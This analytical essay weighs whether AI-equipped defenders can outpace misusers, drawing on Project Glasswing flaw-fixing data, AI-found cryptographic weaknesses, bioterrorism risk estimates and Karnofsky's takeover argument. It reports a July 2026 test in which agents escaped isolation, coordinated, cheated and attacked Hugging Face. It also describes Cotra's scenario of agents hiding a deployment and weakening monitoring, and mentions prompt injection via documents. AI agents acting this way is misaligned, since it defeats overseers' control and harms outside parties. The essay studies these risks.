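Defenders who act on everything an AI tells them will waste much of their time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that Claude models had found in open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, gave those ratings to only 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would have dropped other work for many flaws that could wait.

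However, checking the advice is slow. By November 2, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic (2026) tracks on its dashboard. They confirmed 94.2% of those, but this doesn't show that defenders could skip the review, because the firms count a flaw as valid even if the maintainer later decides not to fix it, for example when attackers can't normally reach the code.

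Some maintainers ask for reports without this review, and Anthropic had already sent 1,129 unreviewed ones by May 22. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that sends such reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, 2026). The results for curl, a program that many others use to transfer data, were poor, and skipping the review had mostly moved the work to the maintainers. They decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works.

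Attackers can also try to deceive a defender's AI, such as by hiding instructions in a document it will read. Barak acknowledges this problem but expects AI systems and people to fall for different tricks, so the two together could be more secure than either alone. That seems plausible if people check the AI's work, which takes time and skills that small institutions often don't have.

### Getting protection installed

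A fix doesn't protect people until they install it. By convention, someone who discovers a software flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, but if a fix comes out within that time, they wait until about 45 days after the fix to give users time to update. If the developer finishes the fix on day 89, the details stay private until about day 134. That is nearly four and a half months, slightly longer than Epoch AI's average estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. An ordinary, responsible repair could therefore take as long as the closed models' entire lead.

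Schneier, Adkins and Evron argue that defenders can no longer assume they will have time to install fixes after a flaw becomes known, or that keeping the details secret will stop attackers from exploiting it. In September 2025, researchers used AI to quickly reproduce hundreds of flaws from public information. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC now wants organizations to install fixes within hours. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. The shorter period would put pressure on slow developers, but expose the users of any developer who still couldn't finish a fix in time.

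So far, attackers seem to be succeeding with old flaws. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The victims needed somebody to deal with known flaws, so better AI for finding unknown ones would have done little for them.

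Uneven adoption is a problem for the idea that good AI will stop bad AI. Suppose AI makes attackers ten times as productive and offers defenders the same improvement. A bank that buys the new tools is roughly where it started. A town hall that can't afford them, or has nobody to run them, faces ten times as many attacks with the defenses it had before. The town hall is in much more danger even though the two sides' AI is equally capable, and even if average security rises.

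Barak thinks that AI companies and governments should respond by helping smaller institutions with routine security work, and that giving defenders better tools should matter at least as much as blocking attackers. He also hopes that defenders could protect many different systems partly by keeping one common layer of AI up to date. That would make installation much faster, but a single undetected flaw in the common layer could expose every institution relying on it.

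### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. On April 7, the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable one. The project later added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

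Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Exploiting flaws matters more to attackers than to defenders, who mainly need to find and fix them, so if Epoch is right, keeping Mythos from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders. Anthropic says that many publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

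In the first month, the organizations with access identified more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated as serious, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan open-source software and found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge security certificates. A forged certificate could make a fake bank website look genuine. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

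Most of the open-source flaws took much longer. The table combines Anthropic's figures with the Cloud Security Alliance's count for May.

| Flaws in open-source software | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known fix | 6% | 12% |

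The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled. Over these 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and fixed about three. At that pace they would need almost four years to work through the existing reports, even if Anthropic never sent another.

This exaggerates the danger somewhat. Some of the reports are wrong or unimportant, and Anthropic doesn't learn of some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. But a published fix may not have reached most users.

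Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the flaws maintainers had fixed, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

VulnCheck is harsher, counting only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws. Garrity had complained in September that the ledger and the dashboard didn't match. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and found the criticism only partly justified. It also noted that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

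Attackers don't seem to have made much use of these flaws yet. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, and found that attackers had exploited two. It takes this as a sign that the flaws weren't as dangerous as Anthropic had suggested. But defenders may also have fixed the worst ones first, or missed some attacks.

The rise in findings marked as duplicates, from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November, is more worrying. Garrity had predicted this, reasoning that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. Many of those people will be defenders, but the rest have no reason to tell anyone about it.

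Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Glasswing's first participants had had exclusive access for nine weeks, less than the 90 days that developers normally get to fix a single flaw. Eighteen days before the release, Anthropic had written that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. If Anthropic solved that problem before the release, defenders kept some of their advantage after June 9. If attackers could get around the safeguards, most software projects had only those nine weeks, and most had not finished fixing their flaws.

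### The cryptographic weaknesses

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a practical amount of time. Because a future quantum computer could solve some of them, governments and companies had already begun moving gradually to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They moved the deadline for switching their own systems to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with the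 most critical systems finishing earlier.

The government had begun warning people three days before. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster switch. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American counterpart through classified channels.

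People who had not been told which algorithms were involved had to guess. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to* (Johnson, 2026) describes a confusing week in which people speculated online that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Secrecy makes it harder for a company to decide which of its systems to replace first. Naming the algorithms would make that decision easier, but it would also show attackers where to look, and they could already tell from the announcement that there was something to find.

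This is about as good a start as defenders could hope for, because they made the discovery first, the replacement already existed, and two rival companies cooperated with each other and with the government. But two things limit how much the head start can achieve.

Hardware is one source of delay. Many devices use cryptography to check that an update comes from the manufacturer, and the NSA warns that the part that does the checking can be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. Owners may have to replace the whole device, which would take time even with AI. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that the best measure of an organization's readiness is now how easily it can change its algorithms, regardless of which one it currently trusts.

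Adversaries are already recording encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. Switching to better encryption in 2027 protects only what people send afterward, not a diplomatic cable or medical record that somebody copied in 2025.

The two companies haven't published when they made their discoveries, so nobody outside can say exactly how much time remains. If they made them in September 2026, and attackers trail by four to seven months in this skill, as AISI found for hacking, then attackers could discover the same weaknesses between January and April 2027. That might be before even Anthropic and OpenAI had finished moving. The gap could be longer, since both companies were testing models that nobody else has, and finding new mathematics may take a lot of computing power. But two companies found weaknesses independently within a short time, which suggests that a third could too.

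### Who moved first

Anthropic had the hacking model before any known criminal group did, and the US government heard about the cryptographic weaknesses before the public did. Supporters of the outmatching argument would predict that defenders would be first in both cases. LeCun and Zuckerberg expected defenders' larger resources to give them better AI, and on this evidence they were right.

But the defenders who could act quickly were mostly the richest ones. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes. Its business customers fixed over 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day, in the three weeks after it released a security tool for them. Open-source maintainers fixed about three a day of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. The ratio between these rates means little because they cover different flaws and very different numbers of people. Anthropic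 attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually depend on volunteers and a slower disclosure process.

Poorer organizations benefited too. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, a clinic with no security staff gets the fix the next time its browser updates itself. Fixes by the companies that run much of the internet's basic infrastructure, many of which had early access to Mythos, also benefit those who depend on them. Concentrating on widely used software was probably the fastest way to protect many people, but it helps much less where nobody installs updates or where a device is too old to receive them.

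Both cases also depended on a company being willing to tell others what it had found. An intelligence agency that discovered the same cryptographic weaknesses might prefer to keep them secret and use them to read other countries' messages. An AI company whose leaders wanted power might also keep such findings to itself. The argument that defenders would outmatch misusers works only if whoever has the best AI uses it to defend everyone, and two examples of companies doing so aren't much evidence about how others would behave.

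Software is also a favorable case for defenders because a finished fix, unlike a vaccine, costs almost nothing to copy. If defenders still leave thousands of flaws open after seven months, despite a head start, a working fix and free distribution, they will probably do worse against a new disease unless they have prepared long before it appears.

### What would count as success

Let R be the time from the first discovery of a danger until protection is in place wherever an attack could do serious harm. Let L be the time from that same discovery until people without special access can carry out the attack. Defenders act in time if

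R < L

R includes the time spent noticing, paying, getting permission, checking and installing. If L is four months, and defenders take one month to report a flaw and two weeks to fix it, they have two and a half months left to get the fix to everybody who needs it. A browser that updates itself can easily meet that deadline. A hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment might miss it, and a factory that has to replace hardware almost certainly will.

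For Project Glasswing, the clearest sign of progress would be maintainers fixing flaws faster than new reports arrive, so that the number of flaws without a known fix fell from 4,458. The number of flaws found is a poor measure because it rises fastest when defenders are falling behind. In cryptography, defenders would succeed if hospitals, power companies and small banks also switched before anyone outside the two companies and their governments worked out the weaknesses. For known flaws, the NCSC should eventually see fewer successful attacks, even if attempts keep increasing.

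How many defenders must act in time depends on what the attacker wants. Someone trying to take control of a country has to overcome its army, its government and its largest companies, the institutions most likely to have early access to the best AI and the money to use it. If only they act in time, that may be enough to deny a misuser a decisive advantage. Someone who only wants to cause harm can look for the defenders who were slowest to act, so many more of them need to act in time.

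## How many adversaries there would be and whether they would act together

Defenders can tolerate some delay if very few people attack them. The outmatching argument depends on human misusers being few, weak and scattered, whereas stories of AI takeover usually involve many AI systems on the same side. Most of what researchers know about human misusers comes from the history of terrorism. They know much less about how AI systems would behave, but an incident in July 2026 provided some evidence.

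### How many people want mass destruction

Aum Shinrikyo had money, staff and a wish to kill on a huge scale, which few private groups have combined. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites estimates that the cult was worth $500 million to $2 billion after adjusting for inflation, and spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and made sarin, a nerve gas, instead. In March 1995 its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult also wanted to rule Japan, but it was hopelessly outmatched in a contest for control, as the argument predicts. Police arrested its leader within two months of the attack, but they didn't prevent the attack itself.

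Few others have gone as far. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Database, which Righetti uses, records 581 attempts by terrorists to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Only 26 of the 130 attempts to get biological agents succeeded. These records probably miss many people who gave up or whom the police quietly stopped. For ricin, a poison from castor beans, public sources list about eight incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

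Attempts to start an epidemic are rare, partly because most terrorists don't want to kill as many people as possible, and a contagious disease could also kill the people they claim to fight for. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had their scientists work on chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread from person to person. The work also takes patience. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on such a weapon, about a third would persist for three months and 8% for a year.

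Members of a doomsday cult, or people who think humanity should die out, may not care whom a plague kills. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in 2025, Karnofsky worries that AI could give a true expert's skill with pathogens to the sort of person who now shoots up a school, often for attention. Mass killing could then become more likely even if people became no more violent.

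A breakdown of catastrophic biological risk by actor, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, depends on this possibility. Its author attributes about 80% of the risk (range 65–95%) to terrorists and other non-state actors, 15% (5–25%) to state weapons programs, and 5% (1–10%) to well-intentioned scientists who accidentally create something terrible. The estimates cover disasters that kill a substantial fraction of humanity and exclude AI systems acting on their own. The author thinks that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because it is technically difficult, and that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

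This basis is thin, and the author admits to relying on "vibes and heuristics." The percentages are also shares of an unstated total risk, so even if terrorists account for 80% of it, the risk they pose could be tiny.

### From a test result to a number of attackers

Righetti, who works at the research organization GovAI, tries to estimate the missing probability. AI companies test whether their models help people with dangerous biology, but a test score doesn't show how many more epidemics to expect. Righetti's method converts one into the other for a single threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five people engineers a virus that kills more than 10,000. It multiplies six factors:

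- the number of people with a given level of training and enough money;
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who could also get materials, avoid detection and release it;
- the share who would actually try in a given year;
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic;
- the average number of deaths if it does.

The AI scenario assumes that a trial finds AI's help raises the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and that security experts rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. The trial of novices with mid-2025 models found no such improvement, so the scenario is about AI more capable than those models. Where the table has two figures, the second is for this scenario.

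| | Biologists with laboratory PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else with enough money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would try each year, per million who could succeed | 0.3, then 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

After allowing for practical obstacles outside the laboratory, Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack today, and 981,000 could in the AI scenario. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The risk grows less than the number of capable people because most of the newcomers aren't expert biologists, the group most likely to try.

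These figures support the claim that such misusers are few. They imply that a pool of nearly a million people would produce roughly one attack a century at present, and one every 15 to 20 years in the AI scenario. But even a few attackers could kill a great many people. Righetti gives each attack about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and an average epidemic kills 2.5 million people.

The estimate is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median estimate of 0.6% with AI's help, compared with 0.1% without it.

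The share who would try is the hardest factor to estimate, and one of Righetti's comparisons for it looks wrong. Righetti estimates about 0.1 assassination attempts against US presidents per million people per year, based on 32 attempts in 400 million person-years (one person living for one year is one person-year). But the US population now adds nearly 400 million person-years every year. If the 32 attempts are the plots listed since the Second World War, the rate for the whole population would be roughly fifty times lower. Righetti also used a count of past bioweapon cases, which gave about 0.01 per million for science graduates, so correcting the assassination rate would probably lower the final estimate without invalidating it.

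Righetti also deliberately leaves out new safeguards, so attackers in the AI scenario have better AI while defenders have no additional protection. The result measures the threat that defenders would have to counter, but can't show whether they would outmatch it.

### States, markets and people with many agents

People who cooperate can accomplish more, but they are easier to catch. Smith and colleagues, whom Righetti cites, found that lone terrorists were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups. This makes a large secret alliance of human misusers unlikely, though some adversaries can avoid this risk.

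CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, calls the Soviet biological weapons program "shockingly large." Righetti cites estimates that it cost $35 billion, nearly 600 times what the Aum Shinrikyo cult spent on its weapons. But the estimates for Iraq and South Africa are only $80 million and $30 million, so a small national program may cost no more than a rich cult can afford. A state's main advantage may instead be that its own police protect its weapons program, so its scientists can work for years without a raid.

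States have reasons for restraint, since a contagious weapon could infect their own citizens and their enemies could retaliate. The Forum author therefore thinks over 80% of the risk from state programs comes from accidental or unauthorized release. Deterrence can't prevent an accident, but superior defenders could still detect and contain the outbreak.

Criminal markets let strangers cooperate without much trust or a shared goal. One person can break into a network, sell the access, and never learn what the buyer does with it. British officials have also seen attackers use illegally resold access to commercial AI models. Such markets make criminals more capable, so counting individuals understates the threat. But most sellers want money and have little to gain from the collapse of the society they spend it in. Their trade makes a damaging attack easier to assemble, but it doesn't unite them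 in an alliance that could take over a country.

One person directing many AI agents is a more serious exception, because the agents need only follow instructions, not share the person's motives. Aum had to recruit believers, and any of them could have gone to the police. Someone who can rent enough compute might need no recruits for planning, hacking or research, though a biological attack would still require physical work. Compute would then be a better measure of an adversary's size than membership. Defenders have far more compute, which is reassuring in a contest for control, but a few malicious people could still mount a large effort.

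### Karnofsky's population argument

Karnofsky's case that AI could defeat humanity without being smarter than humans also starts from compute. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that someone trains the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely, in around 2036. He uses figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra. Training takes 10^30 operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The compute that trained the system could therefore run it for

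10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

which is about 300 million years. Its developer could use the same compute to run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and do research on running more cheaply, so Karnofsky thinks their numbers could soon reach billions.

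The result depends heavily on how much compute each copy needs. If each one needed a hundred times as much, perhaps because it reasoned at length before acting, the starting population would be about 3 million. This would still be a very large organization, but no longer comparable in size to the human population.

Companies have a strong financial reason to create as many AI workers as they can, whereas nobody makes money by increasing the number of terrorists. If the AI workers were secretly hostile, humans would have paid to build most of their own adversaries. Karnofsky expects such systems mostly to behave well while their numbers grow, like a population that avoids hopeless revolts until it sees a chance to win.

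However, he assumes the coordination instead of arguing for it. He asks readers to imagine that people consistently build AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers what would follow. Some people object that many companies and governments would have AI and so would balance one another. He replies that this doesn't help if the AI systems are willing to coordinate against people. That is true, but those who object usually doubt that the AI systems would be willing to do so.

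*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* criticizes this step because bribing officials, deploying military robots and protecting servers from shutdown all seem to require something like a central strategist with an accurate, constantly updated picture of the world. The post asks what abilities an AI would need to maintain a picture as good as the US military's, and what alarms it would set off while acquiring them. It doesn't claim to refute the risk, but argues that the assumption should be stated openly. This seems fair, since 300 million capable workers without a common plan might get in one another's way.

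Karnofsky has since conceded part of the point, telling 80,000 Hours that many of the obstacles to an AI takeover might involve coordination, such as between AI systems at different companies. But he still thought people would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

The population argument can also favor the defenders. Karnofsky hopes that aligned systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people do with evil people (Wiblin and Harris 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). The large number of AIs that makes takeover plausible would then give a human misuser hundreds of millions of opponents. Whether that number is reassuring depends mostly on how correlated misalignment is, since that determines how many systems could end up opposing the defenders.

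### What the July 2026 incident shows

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on a large number of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them.

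The case makes spontaneous coordination much more plausible. No person told the agents to form a group, yet one of them assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the rest, whereas human conspiracies often suffer from members who let others take the risks. The agents also joined the attack despite realizing it was outside their assignment. Their cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict.

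The incident is much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to gain power over anyone, and many had turned to cheating because their tasks were impossible. All of them came from one company, and about 95% were copies of a single model, so the incident doesn't show that AI systems from rival developers would cooperate. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to work together in certain cases, which could explain some of what happened. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behavior arose, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

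Cotra draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks that, compared with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to AI takeover. She expects that by early 2027, AI agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring, and gradually gain control of its research. By then, governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

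One commenter asked how a takeover would work and listed several routes, such as a sudden robot coup or a biological threat, most of which seemed unavailable within six months. Another pointed out that Cotra's forecast for that period covered only the hidden deployment. Her 50% is an unmeasured impression of how far the agents' behavior had changed. I think the incident is good evidence that many copies of one model can become a single adversary without anyone intending it, but weak evidence that their goal would be to take over.

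### Many attempts or one large one

Whether adversaries act together matters a great deal for seizing control, and much less for a single act of destruction. The earlier example of 100 attempts against defenses that stop 99% of attacks is one case of a general formula. If n people each make one independent attempt, and each has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

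1 − (1 − p)^n

With a thousand attempts and a 0.1% chance each, this comes to about 63%.

| Independent attempts | Each has a 1% chance | Each has a 0.1% chance | Each has a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

If AI makes ten times as many people willing and able to attempt an attack, defenders have to make each attempt one-tenth as likely to succeed to keep the overall risk the same. Having AI as capable as the attackers' doesn't guarantee that they can.

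The formula also works for years instead of people. If Righetti's annual probabilities stayed the same for 50 years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 7% at the present rate and about 41% in the AI scenario, even if none of the attackers knew about the others.

The 63% figure assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. It is too high if one defense blocks nearly everyone, as might happen if a government gets control of an ingredient that all thousand people need. Attempts also come one after another, so defenders and attackers can both learn from early failures. If the attackers improve with each failure, the 63% is too low.

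Repeated attempts are much less useful to people who want control. If every group is far too weak to hold a country against its army, the thousandth attempt is about as unlikely to succeed as the first. If one group did seize a capital, the others would be among its rivals. To fight as one force, the groups would have to agree on a leader, keep the plan secret, and trust one another to share the gains.

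The same distinction applies to AI systems. Individually weak systems could take over only if many of them acted together, or at least did not oppose one another. But one misaligned system might be able to release a pathogen even if every other AI were trying to stop it.

### Releasing a misaligned system on purpose

The two populations can also overlap, because a person could deliberately release an AI system that nobody controls. Someone who wanted humanity to die out might remove an open-weight model's safeguards, give it a destructive goal, and let it copy itself onto rented or hacked servers. Karnofsky's argument covers this case because it concerns AI directed at defeating humanity "for whatever reason."

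One malicious person could then start something that grows far beyond that person's own resources. How far it grew would depend on the AI systems already running. Karnofsky thinks a single escaped system could be especially dangerous in a world that had limited human-level AI to a small part of its compute, because the system would have little competition for servers. In a world full of aligned AI, it would start with a few copies against a great many defenders, much like a terrorist group. If many existing systems were misaligned, it might find allies.

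If someone releases an AI system that then stops obeying them and causes a catastrophe, a forecaster could reasonably count it as either misuse or misalignment. Releasing the system is a human choice, so the number of people who want mass destruction affects how often it happens. But a system that no longer obeys the person who released it is misaligned by the usual definition. Most published estimates don't specify which category they would put this case in.
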